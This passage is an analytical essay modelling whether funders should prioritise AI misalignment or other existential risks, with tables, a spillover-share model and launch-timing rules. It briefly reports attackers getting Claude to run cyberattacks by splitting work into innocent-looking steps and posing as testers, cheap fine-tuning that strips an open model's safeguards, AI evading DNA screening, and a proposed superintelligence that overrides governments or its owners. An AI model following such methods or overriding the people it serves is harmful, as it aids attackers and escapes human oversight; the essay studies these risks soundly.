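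The comparison assumes that AI is equally dangerous in either order. Bostrom considered the possibility that AI would be less dangerous if it came second, because facing an easier challenge first might push countries to cooperate and build better institutions. If the risk from AI is otherwise 10 percent, these changes would have to reduce it to about 2 percent to make up for the 8 percent risk from the earlier technologies. If the risk is otherwise 50 percent, reducing it to a little under 46 percent would be enough. The objection is therefore much stronger for people who are very pessimistic about AI.

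Deciding which technology should come first also doesn't settle how soon to build it. In 2003, Bostrom concluded that building superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care, seemed to be the way to minimise overall risk. By 2014 he had changed the emphasis. Building superintelligence ten years sooner avoids another technology's transition risk only if superintelligence then arrives before that technology instead of after it, and he thought the extra ten years might make the AI safer. The best date depends on how quickly safety improves.

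Most funders can do little about the order in which technologies arrive, but the order they expect should still affect what they fund, because the order determines how long each of the other risks will last.

### A model of exposure

The following model illustrates the effect with round numbers, which are not forecasts. Superintelligence arrives in year *T* = 10 and has a 10 percent chance of being fatally misaligned. All other existential catastrophes have a combined hazard rate of 0.2 percent a year, which amounts to about 18 percent over a century. If the AI is aligned, from then on it removes a fraction *f* of these other risks, called the spillover share.

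Aligned AI removes none of the other risks when *f* = 0 and all of them when *f* = 1. The second case is the "all or nothing" view that Forethought describes and rejects. The next section covers realistic values of *f*.

The chance of surviving the next 100 years is

*S* = 0.9 × exp(−0.002 × *E*), where *E* = *T* + (100 − *T*)(1 − *f*)

*E* is the number of years of exposure to the other risks. The years before the AI arrives count in full, and each year afterwards counts as 1 − *f* of a year. If *f* = 0.5, exposure is 10 + 90 × 0.5 = 55 years. The exponential term is the chance of avoiding all the other catastrophes over those years, and is almost equal to 0.998 raised to the power *E*.

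Now suppose a funder can halve either the chance of misalignment, from 10 to 5 percent, or the hazard from everything else, from 0.2 to 0.1 percent a year.

| Spillover share | Survival with no extra work | After halving the other risks | After halving misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* = 0 | 73.7% | 81.4% | 77.8% |
| *f* = 0.5 | 80.6% | 85.2% | 85.1% |
| *f* = 1 | 88.2% | 89.1% | 93.1% |

If aligned AI does nothing about the other risks, halving them is nearly twice as good as halving the chance of misalignment, but if it removes them all, halving the chance of misalignment is more than five times as good as halving the other risks. The chance of misalignment and the yearly hazard are the same in both cases.

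The ranking reverses mostly because work on the other risks becomes less valuable. As *f* goes from 0 to 1, the gain from halving those risks drops from 7.7 percentage points to 0.9, while the gain from halving misalignment rises only from 4.1 to 4.9. The AI already has a 90 percent chance of being aligned, so most of its protection would come without extra alignment work. Halving misalignment leads to successful AI in another 5 percent of futures, and a larger *f* makes humanity somewhat more likely to survive the century in those futures.

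People who argue for putting alignment first often give alignment work full credit for removing all the other risks that an aligned AI would remove. In this model, the work deserves credit only for how much it raises the chance that the AI is aligned. That is still enough to put alignment first when *f* is high.

### The break-even point

Halving misalignment multiplies the chance of survival by 0.95/0.9, or about 1.056, whatever *E* is. Halving the other hazard changes exp(−0.002*E*) to exp(−0.001*E*), which multiplies survival by exp(0.001*E*). The two are equally good when

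exp(0.001 × *E*) = 0.95/0.9, so *E* = 1,000 × ln(0.95/0.9) ≈ 54 years

Halving misalignment is better if exposure is less than 54 years, and halving the other risks is better if it is longer. If AI arrives in year 10, exposure is 54 years when *f* is about 0.51, so aligned AI has to remove just over half of the other risks for misalignment to rank first. If aligned AI removes all of them, exposure equals *T*, so misalignment ranks first if the AI arrives within about 54 years.

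Over 54 years, the chance of one of the other catastrophes is a little over 10 percent, almost the same as the chance of misalignment. So, as a simple approximation, the funder should compare the chance of misalignment with the part of the other risks that AI will not remove, either because the catastrophe would come too early or because aligned AI could not prevent it.

The break-even point is sensitive to the chance of misalignment:

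| Chance of fatal misalignment | Break-even exposure | Spillover share above which halving misalignment is better, if *T* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26 years | 0.82 |
| 10% | 54 years | 0.51 |
| 15% | 85 years | 0.17 |
| 20% | 118 years | any value |

Published estimates cover much of this range. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models whether rival countries would do better to pause than to race, uses a 15 percent chance of catastrophe from superintelligence. It bases this partly on surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, in which 38 to 51 percent of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more. These results show that the worry is common, but they are not enough by themselves to derive a 15 percent estimate.

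*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes two higher estimates. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited AI researchers, gave a 20 percent chance in 2023 that AI "turns out catastrophic". Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation. At 20 percent or more, misalignment ranks first in the model even if aligned AI does not reduce the other risks.

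But like Ord's 1 in 10, these estimates may include more than misalignment. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* mentions, for example, AI that upsets the balance between nuclear powers. Making AI obedient would not remove that danger or stop people from using AI to seize power. If such dangers accounted for half of a 10 percent estimate, the chance of misalignment would be 5 percent, and aligned AI would have to remove at least 82 percent of the other risks for misalignment to rank first. Adding the misuse of AI to those other risks would raise the requirement.

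### Late arrival, or none

The model assumes that aligned AI starts protecting people as soon as it arrives. There may be a delay, first while AI advances from human level to superintelligence and then while people build whatever defences it designs. McAleese cites a 2014 survey in which the median expert gave a 10 percent chance that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within two years, and a 75 percent chance within thirty. The survey predates modern language models, so it is weak evidence about how long the delay would be.

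Solving alignment can remain the better choice even if the aligned AI's protection is delayed. If misalignment would cause a catastrophe in year 10 but an aligned AI's protection began only in year 30, exposure would be 30 years with *f* = 1, still well below 54. Halving the other risks would become better only if protection began more than 44 years after the AI arrived.

The chance that superintelligence never arrives this century has a larger effect. If it never arrives, its misalignment poses no risk, but the other risks continue for the full hundred years. Suppose it has a 50 percent chance of arriving in year 10, with *f* = 1, and otherwise does not arrive. Halving the risk of misalignment then raises the chance of survival by 2.5 percentage points, because it helps only if superintelligence arrives. Halving the other risks raises the chance of survival by 4.7 points, nearly all of which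 comes from the futures without superintelligence.

The general calculation uses the gains in each kind of future. Where AI arrives, halving misalignment is better by about 4.0 points (4.9 minus 0.9). Where it does not, halving the other risks is better by 8.6 points, since survival rises from 81.9 to 90.5 percent. If *π* is the chance of arrival, the two options are equally good when

4.0 × *π* = 8.6 × (1 − *π*), so *π* ≈ 68 percent

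Someone who puts the chance below 68 percent should therefore halve the other risks first, even if aligned AI would remove all of them. An average arrival date would obscure this, because a certain arrival in year 50 favours work on misalignment, while a 50 percent chance of arrival in year 10 and a 50 percent chance of no arrival at all favour work on the other risks.

The calculation treats the 10 percent chance of misalignment as conditional on superintelligence arriving. The 38 percent survey figure is also conditional, since respondents were asked to assume that AI had come to outperform humans at all tasks. Ord's 1 in 10, however, is the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years, which already allows for the possibility that nobody builds such a system. If that estimate is right and superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of arriving, the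 chance of misalignment if it does arrive is 20 percent. Holding the overall risk at 10 percent lowers the break-even chance of arrival from 68 to about 47 percent. A funder who treats Ord's number as conditional will therefore discount twice for the possibility that superintelligence arrives late or never, and will rank AI too low.

### Ord's estimates in the model

The hazard of 0.2 percent a year is about twice what Ord's estimates imply for all risks except AI. With his figures, the ranking no longer reverses. The next table again assumes that AI is certain to arrive in year 10 and has a 10 percent chance of fatal misalignment.

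| Other risk | Spillover share | Gain from halving it | Gain from halving misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics only, 1 in 30 per century | *f* = 0 | 1.5 points | 4.8 points |
| Engineered pandemics only, 1 in 30 per century | *f* = 1 | 0.2 points | 5.0 points |
| Everything except AI, about 9% per century | *f* = 0 | 3.8 points | 4.6 points |
| Everything except AI, about 9% per century | *f* = 1 | 0.4 points | 5.0 points |

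AI ranks ahead of engineered pandemics whatever *f* is. Even if aligned AI did nothing about pandemics, halving misalignment risk would be about three times as good as halving pandemic risk. A larger spillover share only increases that ratio, to about 33 when *f* = 1. If AI might never arrive, pandemics could still rank first, but with *f* = 1 the chance of arrival would have to be below about 25 percent.

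Misalignment's lead over all non-AI risks combined is much smaller. With *f* = 0, halving misalignment risk is only a fifth better than halving all the others, a difference well within the uncertainty of Ord's estimates. If the other risks were twice as large, halving them would rank first at *f* = 0, and the order would again depend on the spillover share. But halving all the other risks is far more ambitious than halving the risk from pandemics. It would require halving Ord's "unforeseen" risks too, which make up more than a third of the non-AI total and which nobody can work on directly.

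If the chance of misalignment is 10 percent, the other risks can rank first only if they total more than about 10.2 percent over the century. Below that level, misalignment ranks first even if exposure to the other risks lasts the full hundred years. A funder who expects superintelligence to arrive should therefore estimate the total of the other risks before estimating *f*, because *f* may not affect the order.

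### Danger concentrated before AI arrives

A constant hazard is a poor description of risks from new technologies. If the most dangerous technologies are fifty years away, almost all of the other risk falls after year 10, and an aligned AI could remove it. Misalignment then ranks first by a wider margin than in the model. If the danger is concentrated in the next few years, perhaps because AI that is not yet superintelligent helps people make pathogens, work on the other risks becomes more valuable.

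With *f* = 1 and AI arriving in year 10, the two options are equally good if the other risks are concentrated enough to have about a 10 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe within those ten years. That is roughly 1.1 percent a year, more than five times the rate in the model and about twelve times the average rate that Ord's estimates imply.

One argument for expecting such a high rate starts from the absence of visible aliens. *Superintelligence 27*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, attributes it to Kenzi Amodei, who was responding to Bostrom's view that the yearly risk before AI is low. Astronomers can detect around 10²² stars but have found no sign of a civilisation spreading among them. At least one step between a star's formation and such a civilisation, known as the Great Filter, must therefore be extremely hard to pass. If that step is still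 ahead of humanity, we will probably fail at it too.

A misaligned superintelligence that spread through space would be as visible as the civilisation it replaced, so it is a poor candidate for the Great Filter. If an aligned superintelligence would also make its civilisation fairly safe, the filter probably comes before superintelligence. The argument therefore lowers the estimated risk from AI and raises the estimate for any danger that could come first, including those nobody has thought of.

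One participant in the reading group objected that an AI could destroy a civilisation without then colonising space, in which case we could learn nothing from the empty sky about how likely that is. Another thought that the known risks did not look nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation, which suggested that the hard step was already in the past. That step could be the origin of life, since nobody knows how hard it is for life to begin.

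These objections make the argument a weak guide to funding. It gives a reason to take unknown early dangers somewhat more seriously, but no reason to think that the next ten years carry a 10 percent risk. Funders also cannot use it to choose which of those dangers to work on.

### How long the work keeps its effect

In the model, a solution that halves the other risks halves them for the whole century. A rule requiring better ventilation in new buildings might protect people for many decades, but a team that monitors sewage for new viruses may stop when its grant ends.

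If the work halves the other hazard for twenty years rather than permanently, it raises survival by only 1.5 percentage points even with *f* = 0, compared with 4.1 for halving misalignment. Work on the other risks therefore has the advantage shown in the first row of the earlier table only if its effect lasts. Without protection from aligned AI, the effect has to last at least 54 years to match halving misalignment. With *f* = 1, halving the other hazard after year 10 adds nothing, so a ten-year programme achieves as much as a permanent one.

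Alignment work needs to last only until humanity is through the transition, but it has to work on the system people actually build. Methods that work on today's AI but fail on a superintelligence would leave the 10 percent risk unchanged.

The ranking also depends on the choice of a hundred years, because any risks that aligned AI leaves in place continue after the century ends. Over a thousand years, with the other assumptions unchanged, aligned AI would have to remove about 96 percent of the other risks for misalignment to rank first, compared with 51 percent over a hundred years. This is a reason to care about risks that would survive the arrival of aligned AI, but a much weaker reason to fund ordinary work on pandemics or nuclear war now, because hardly any such work would still halve the risk several centuries from now.

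### The assumption of equal cost

The model's ranking depends on the chance of misalignment, the size and timing of the other risks, the spillover share, and whether and when superintelligence arrives. It also depends on the assumption, unrelated to AI's effects, that halving the chance of misalignment takes as many resources as halving all the other risks.

There is no evidence that halving misalignment risk costs the same as halving the other risks. With *f* = 1, halving misalignment risk gains about 5.5 times as much as halving the others, so it is the better use of money unless it costs more than 5.5 times as much. With *f* = 0, halving the other risks is better unless it costs more than 1.9 times as much as halving misalignment risk. Estimating these costs requires evidence about what work in each field achieves.

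How much someone can do about each risk also varies from person to person. *A pseudo mathematical formulation of direct work choice*, a forum post that weighs each risk's size against its tractability, includes the reply that many people could do far more about another risk than about AI, even if AI is the larger danger. An experienced virologist who would have to retrain to work on alignment could easily do more than 5.5 times as much about another risk.

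## How much of the other risks an aligned AI would remove

In the model, when the chance of fatal misalignment was 10 percent and the other risks were large, misalignment ranked first only if the spillover share *f* was above about a half. Nobody can measure *f* before a superintelligence exists, but we can ask how a superintelligence would prevent each kind of catastrophe and who would have to cooperate.

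### The case for a share close to 1

McAleese argues that an aligned superintelligence would, by definition, not threaten humanity and be powerful enough to eliminate every later risk. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds work on existential risk, reasons about biology much as Yudkowsky did about nanotechnology. In an interview quoted in Issawiki's *AI will solve everything argument against AI safety*, he gives this argument as one reason for working on AI safety instead of biosafety.

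The definition of superintelligence does not establish that an aligned one would remove the other risks. A superintelligence far exceeds humans at intellectual work, but preventing a catastrophe may also take laboratories, money or force, and its advice to a government won't help if the government ignores it. A superintelligence might be persuasive and rich enough to get its way, but if it overrode a government's refusal, it would no longer be doing what that government intended.

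McAleese is more cautious about particular technologies. He writes that an aligned superintelligence would probably improve humanity's chances of getting through their invention safely. He adds that if synthetic biology let anyone cause an existential catastrophe, survival might require universal surveillance or much better global coordination.

The next table separates what an AI could achieve through knowledge alone from what would need governments to act or people to give the AI authority.

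| Risk | Knowledge alone | Action by governments | Authority for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemics | Designs for vaccines, drugs and sensors | Trials, stockpiles, air filters, screening of DNA orders | Monitoring or closing laboratories |
| Nuclear war | Better early warning, ideas for treaties | Signing and obeying treaties | Stopping an attack by force |
| Climate change | Cheap clean energy | Paying to remove carbon dioxide | Little |
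| Asteroids and supervolcanoes | Forecasts, deflection methods, food grown without sunlight | Building the defences | Little |
| Other AI systems | Alignment methods that rivals can copy | Limits on dangerous training | Inspecting or blocking rival systems |
| Seizure of power by people | Exposure of plots | Courts, elections, divided control of AI | Refusing orders, even from its owners |

Nearly all the non-AI risk in Ord's estimates comes from new technologies. Engineered pandemics account for about 37 percent of it, and other new technologies, including unforeseen ones, account for about 59 percent. An AI that eliminated only the remaining risks would have a spillover share below 4 percent.

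### Pandemics

An aligned superintelligence could probably design a vaccine for a new virus within hours, but vaccine design is already fast. Moderna settled on its Covid vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised it eleven months later. Trials and manufacturing took most of those eleven months, so an AI would have to shorten those steps to make much difference. It might predict side effects well enough that small trials would be sufficient, but regulators would have to accept smaller trials.

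Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes using AI to screen for people trying to synthesise dangerous viruses and to detect a spreading virus early enough to contain it. DNA suppliers and health agencies would have to adopt these systems, and a single supplier that refused could still sell DNA to someone making such a virus.

Buildings could also protect people. In *Which Future?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2026) credits Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, with the observation that laboratory space built to contain dangerous airborne germs costs only a small multiple of ordinary property in San Francisco. Both cost very roughly $1,000 a square foot. A frightened rich society could therefore afford to protect many of its buildings. This is less encouraging for the rest of the world, where most people live in much cheaper buildings.

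None of these defences stops a determined group from trying again. To prevent every attempt, an AI would need to know what happens in every capable laboratory and have the power to intervene. With good defences, aligned AI could therefore remove a large share of pandemic risk, but removing nearly all of it would probably require surveillance that many governments would resist.

### Nuclear war

A country may refuse to let foreign inspectors examine a warhead because they would learn how it works. Forethought suggests that AI arms inspectors could verify treaties without leaking such secrets, and that AI negotiators could find agreements that human negotiators miss. These tools would help governments that want an agreement but do not trust each other, though they would do little about a government that wants its neighbour's territory.

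*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a post by an alignment researcher, describes what it would take to stop such a government. The night watchman would be an artificial superintelligence (ASI) with the narrow job of keeping the peace between countries and preventing catastrophes such as bioterrorism. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would warn Russia that the invasion would fail. If Russia went ahead anyway, the ASI would destroy the Russian weapons without injuring anyone.

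The United States and China might create this AI by treaty, after agreeing on its duties and checking that its developers had trained it to carry them out. The proposal allows for ugly compromises, such as an exception for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The major powers would all have to agree to any change in the AI's goals.

A commenter pointed out that countries now negotiate knowing that war is the last resort. If an AI bans war, something else has to determine what happens when talks fail. On Earth that could be existing property rights, but nobody owns the resources of space, so the powers might have to settle very hard questions before agreeing to the AI. Another commenter noted that powerful countries have rarely deferred to impartial human judges, even when they were available. If the obstacle is that these countries are unwilling to defer, making the judge more intelligent may not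 help.

Preventing nuclear war would reduce existential risk by more than Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 suggests. *Artificial intelligence as exit strategy from the age of acute existential risk* calls nuclear war a funnel for many lesser risks, because crises that humanity would otherwise survive can escalate into nuclear war. An AI that prevented war would also remove the danger that war adds to other risks.

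### Climate change and natural hazards

Knowledge from an aligned AI could help most with climate change. If the AI found a way to make clean power much cheaper than coal, people would switch to save money, even without a treaty. Removing carbon dioxide already in the air is different, because whoever pays for it shares the benefit with everyone else.

McAleese expects a superintelligence to reduce the risks from asteroids and volcanoes by inventing protective technologies or helping people settle beyond Earth, so that civilisation would survive the loss of the planet. People have already begun learning to deflect asteroids without a superintelligence. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. Nobody knows how to stop a supervolcano from erupting, but producing food without sunlight would help people survive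 the cold years afterwards.

An aligned AI might remove nearly all these natural risks and still barely change the ranking, because Ord puts their total at only 1 in 10,000 per century. Settlements beyond Earth would matter more if they also protected against pandemics. To do so, they would have to survive without supplies from Earth and keep infected visitors out. They would offer little protection from a hostile superintelligence that could follow people into space.

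### Other AI systems

Even if the first superintelligence is aligned, later ones may not be. Like Yudkowsky, McAleese thinks the first aligned system could stop dangerous rivals, so he considers the risk from later systems low. This "night watchman" would audit other advanced systems or block their training. It would also keep improving itself so that it could safely permit more capable rivals over time.

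Without such authority, aligned systems would have to defend people against unaligned ones. In the discussion below *Six thoughts on AI safety*, one participant argued that unaligned superintelligences need not destroy the world if aligned ones completely dominated them. He thought that denying this amounts to assuming that attack has an infinite advantage over defence. His claim seems too strong, because even a modest advantage could be fatal if the defenders have to succeed every time. But his argument is reasonable for attacks that defenders can see coming and recover from.

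An aligned AI could also publish its alignment methods, which would help careful developers but not someone who wants an AI without restrictions.

### Seizure of power by people

Alignment could increase the risk that a small group takes permanent control. A dictator needs soldiers, police and officials who obey, and they sometimes refuse. AI that reliably follows orders could replace many of them. Forethought lists takeover by the people who control superintelligence as a separate challenge from takeover by AI. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Forethought also warns that some coordination tools could help small cliques keep power.

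To reduce this risk, an AI would have to refuse certain orders from its owners, and the owners would have to be unable to retrain it. The night watchman is also meant to prevent AI from entrenching authoritarian rule, but anyone who secretly controlled the night watchman's goals would control the strongest force on Earth.

Tables of other risks usually leave out a permanent seizure of power, which makes *f*, the share of the other risks that an aligned AI would remove, look higher than it is. Suppose an aligned AI removes 60 percent of Ord's 9 percentage points of non-AI risk. If a permanent seizure of power adds 4 points and the AI removes none of them, *f* falls from 0.60 to about 0.42.

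### What the AI is aligned with

These differences arise partly because "aligned" can have at least three meanings. An AI aligned with a user's tasks does what the user asks, competently and without hidden plans. An AI aligned with human values also takes account of what people in general care about now. An AI aligned with idealized values pursues what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Yudkowsky proposed a version of this last idea in 2004, called coherent extrapolated volition.

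Companies mostly train models for the first target, and also to follow rules for refusing harmful requests. They can easily collect judgements about whether a program works or an email reads well, but nobody has comparable data about what a just world looks like. Customers also pay for models that can write good programs and emails.

An AI aligned only to do the tasks it is given will help a vaccine developer, but only its refusals stop it from helping a weapon maker. An AI aligned with human values would want neither a pandemic nor a war, but people's values conflict. For example, many people want both safety from bioterrorism and privacy from the surveillance that could provide it. Idealized values would presumably settle such conflicts well. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2022 that directing superintelligence at humanity's ideals would guarantee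 a wonderful future. That claim is close to true by definition, but nobody knows how to direct a superintelligence this way or how to check that it has worked.

The following shares are guesses that show how much the target could matter. The last two rows assume that governments follow the AI's advice or let it act.

| Aligned with | Engineered pandemics (3.3 points) | Unforeseen and other new technologies (5.3 points) | All other non-AI risks (0.3 points) | Overall *f* |
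|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user's tasks | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| Human values | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.58 |
| Idealized values | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Each overall figure is the average of the three shares, weighted by Ord's estimates. The middle figure is only slightly above the earlier model's break-even share of 0.51, so small changes to the guesses would reverse the ranking.

Aligning AI with idealized values is also harder than aligning it with tasks, so it would be a mistake to combine the high *f* of idealized values with the 90 percent chance of success that might apply to tasks. In the earlier model, AI aligned with tasks gives a 76 percent chance of surviving the century if the chance of fatal failure is 10 percent. Aiming for idealized values does better only if its chance of fatal failure is below about 21 percent. At 30 percent, the chance of survival falls to 68 percent.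 Aiming for idealized values would be safer if a failed attempt still produced an AI that did its tasks.

### Nielsen's argument that alignment leaves the danger in place

*ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) argues that people worry too much about whether superintelligence escapes control and too little about the power it gives to whoever has it. Deep knowledge of nature can be used for good or harm. Quantum mechanics, for example, contributed to both semiconductors and nuclear weapons. An AI that discovers much more about nature will therefore discover more ways to destroy things.

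Nielsen's main fear is a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple technology that could kill nearly everyone. One candidate is mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of the natural ones. Immune systems might fail to recognise these bacteria. In 2024, scientists who had worked towards mirror life publicly abandoned that work and warned others about it.

An aligned AI might refuse to help with such things, but Nielsen expects other people to build versions that will help. Armies and some open-source developers will want AI without restrictions. Removing restrictions can be cheap. A group that included the biologist Kevin Esvelt made an open language model much more helpful for obtaining pandemic viruses by spending a few hundred dollars on further training. Nielsen also points out that alignment methods made chatbots polite enough to sell, which attracted money and sped up the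 race to superintelligence.

Nielsen compares aligning an AI to making matches safe. But societies control fire mainly through building materials, alarms, inspections and fire brigades. In 2014 the United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection and still lost $55 billion to fires. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen calls the equivalent work for AI "external alignment", and thinks it is slower and more expensive than work on the AI itself and attracts less commercial investment.

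If he is right, *f* could be negative, which its definition does not allow. If aligned AI made the other risks 50 percent larger from year 10, the chance of surviving the century in the earlier model would be 67 percent, compared with 74 percent if aligned AI had no effect on them. Halving the other risks would then be about three times as valuable as halving the risk of misalignment.

The post *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* applies similar reasoning to biology. Nobody can yet make a pathogen that would kill everyone, so any progress that makes it possible raises the risk, even if defence improves too. The post concludes that AI could speed up biology safely only if the AI controlled how people used the knowledge. But it concedes that the total risk might be lower than if humans made the same discoveries over a century. AI could raise the risk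 per year while lowering the risk per discovery, and *f* depends on the total risk over the whole period.

One reply to Nielsen is that recipes for ruin may not exist. He accepts that intuitions about this differ and that the evidence cannot settle it. Another is that humanity may meet smaller dangers first and learn from them, as it did with the ozone hole. Nielsen finds this convincing in the short term but fears that AI would discover dangers faster than institutions could respond. A third is that a careful superintelligence might foresee dangerous technologies and decline to develop them, as scientists did with mirror life, though this works only if no rival goes ahead.

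Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and colleague of Nielsen's, raised the most important objection, which is that if one superintelligence ends up dominating the world, everything depends on whether it is aligned. Nielsen answers that alignment would still be only part of the goal, that companies will pay for it anyway, and that working on it has probably hastened such an outcome. These points bear on whether the next person should work on alignment, but they do not show that a dominant aligned AI would fail to prevent other catastrophes. Nielsen's case for a low *f* is therefore strong if many groups control powerful AI, but much weaker if one trustworthy system can restrain the rest.

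### Whether survival is enough

An AI could prevent extinction and still leave much of the existential risk in place. People might use obedient AI to lock in today's values forever, much as medieval rulers might have locked in theirs. People might also create huge numbers of digital minds and treat them badly. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017), by Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor, argues that risks of suffering on an enormous scale are comparable to extinction in severity and probability. A superintelligence could cause such suffering or help prevent it.

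Defenders of the "alignment first" view can answer that an aligned AI would help people think about such questions, and Forethought includes AI for philosophy among the tools worth developing early. This helps only if powerful people want to reconsider their values, and they may have trouble judging advice from an AI much cleverer than they are. Survival also leaves time to correct mistakes, which is a good reason to put survival first, but this doesn't apply to mistakes that become permanent before anyone corrects them. Anyone who counts those mistakes as existential catastrophes has to include them among the other risks, and aligned AI may remove only a small share of those risks.

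Nielsen also argues that every society, including one run by AIs, would have to keep protecting itself from the next powerful thing it created. A high *f* in the first decade after superintelligence arrives does not guarantee a high *f* for the whole century.

### What AI did for defence in 2025 and 2026

AI has both weakened and strengthened biosecurity. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI design tools could rewrite the sequences of toxins and other dangerous proteins so that some of the software that screens DNA orders missed them. Before publishing, they worked with the software's makers on a fix, and the updated programs caught about 97 percent of the variants most likely to work. The team made none of the toxins, so the study could not show how many variants would have been dangerous.

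A month earlier, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of about 300 designs worked, and a mixture of them killed bacteria that resisted the natural virus. That could lead to new treatments for infections that antibiotics no longer cure. The developers of a related model, Evo 2, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data to keep it from designing human viruses. The model is bad at producing them, but Nielsen thinks anyone could undo the protection by training it further, because the developers released it openly.

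In a January 2026 interview, *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience argued that safety tests focus too much on novices. He is more worried about people with some scientific training, who could get the expertise they lack from AI.

Defenders have had clearer successes in computer security. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, AI systems working without human help found 54 of the software flaws that the organisers had planted and fixed 43. They also found 18 real flaws. The average cost was about $152 per task. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. It was much worse at turning flaws into working attacks, succeeding only twice in several hundred attempts. That gap favoured defenders at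 the time, but models have improved since.

Attackers have benefited too. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, a few of them successfully. The AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The attackers had divided the operation into harmless-looking steps and told Claude that it was testing a company's defences. Claude was doing the tasks its users set, so aligning an AI with its users' tasks is weak protection against misuse.

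A software company can send a patch to millions of computers overnight, while health services have to deliver a vaccine to each person. A superintelligence would face the same difference, because the difference depends on how defences reach people, not on how clever their designer is. The successes are weaker evidence about *f* itself, because none of these systems had authority over governments or rival AIs, and a superintelligence might invent defences unlike any that exist now.

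### Other shared solutions

Stronger international governance could also reduce several risks at once. Inspections, limits on dangerous research and reliable ways to settle disputes would help with pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, and they could start working before a superintelligence arrives. In the earlier model with *f* = 0.5, cutting both misalignment and the other risks by a quarter raises the chance of survival to about 85 percent, the same as halving either one alone. But it is hard to get rival governments to agree and keep agreeing, and a world authority strong enough to enforce everything could itself become a lasting tyranny. The night watchman faces the first problem too, since creating it also depends on a treaty.

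Better defences against disease would also help with more than one risk, but less than an aligned AI would. The forum thread *Ajeya's quick takes* notes that a hostile AI might use biological weapons to take over, so protection against pandemics would reduce some AI risk too. The effect is limited because an AI could use other methods.

Refuges could keep a small population alive through a pandemic or a nuclear or volcanic winter. In 2020, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared twenty island nations as refuges from an extreme pandemic and ranked Australia, New Zealand and Iceland highest. One country can prepare a refuge alone, without a superintelligence or a treaty. But a refuge would do little against an AI that hunted down survivors, or against a permanent dictatorship that controlled the whole world, including the refuge.

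## When to bring a risky shared solution into use

The exposure model took the arrival date of superintelligence as given. If governments or companies can choose the date, they face a trade-off. Each year of delay gives researchers more time to make the system safer but also exposes humanity for another year to wars, pandemics and other catastrophes that the system could prevent.

Launching the shared solution is a one-off transition risk, while the dangers it would remove are a state risk that builds up during the wait. Other remedies involve the same choice between launching and waiting. A geoengineering scheme, for example, might permanently reduce the risk from climate change but cause a catastrophe if launched carelessly.

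### A rule for the launch date

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises a minimalist model from 2021 that balances the two risks. It assumes that an aligned superintelligence removes every other existential risk, that a misaligned one causes extinction, and that the only aim is to maximise humanity's chance of ending up with an aligned one. If the launch happens in year *t*, that chance is

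*S*(*t*) × *p*(*t*)

where *S* is the chance that humanity survives until year *t* and *p* is the chance that the AI is aligned if people launch it then. Waiting a little longer reduces *S* by the background hazard *m* and increases *p* by whatever safety research achieves. The product grows as long as *p* rises proportionally faster than *m*. If another year of research would raise *p* from 80 to 82 percent, for instance, that is a proportional gain of 2.5 percent, so waiting is worthwhile unless the background hazard is above 2.5 percent a year.

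To get a definite threshold, suppose that the chance of misalignment, *q* = 1 − *p*, falls at a steady proportional rate *k*. Then *p* rises by *kq* a year, and waiting stops being worthwhile when

*kq* / (1 − *q*) = *m*, so *q* = *m* / (*m* + *k*)

If *k* is 10 percent a year and *m* is 0.1 percent, humanity should launch once the chance of misalignment has fallen to about 1 percent. If *m* is 1 percent, it should launch at about 9 percent. Ord's risk estimates for everything except AI average roughly 0.1 percent a year, which matches the first case.

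The next table gives the chance of success when the risk of misalignment starts at 10 percent and falls at 10 percent a year.

| Years of waiting | Success if *m* = 0.1% a year | Success if *m* = 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 95.4% | 87.2% |
| 23 | 96.7% | 78.7% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 60.6% |

With the lower hazard, the best wait is 23 years. Waiting 27 years longer than that loses less than two percentage points, while launching at once loses almost seven. With the higher hazard, the best wait is about one year, and long delays are very harmful. Someone who accepts Ord's figures should therefore worry more about launching too early than too late.

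If safety research stops making progress, *k* is zero and the threshold rises to 100 percent, so under the rule humanity should launch however dangerous the system is. This is because a constant hazard eventually kills everyone, and launching is the only escape in the model. But people can also reduce *m* directly, by preventing wars and pandemics, and stalled research may resume. The rule compares launching now only with waiting slightly longer, so it can fail to account for a breakthrough that is thirty years away.

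The model also assumes that aligned AI removes all the other risks. If it removes only the spillover share *f*, the rest continue whether or not anyone launches the AI, and a year of delay adds only *f* × *m* to the risk. The threshold becomes *fm* / (*fm* + *k*). With *m* at 1 percent and *f* at 0.5, it falls from about 9 percent to just under 5 percent. If *f* is zero, the other risks are no reason to hurry, and if superintelligence would make them worse, they are a reason to wait.

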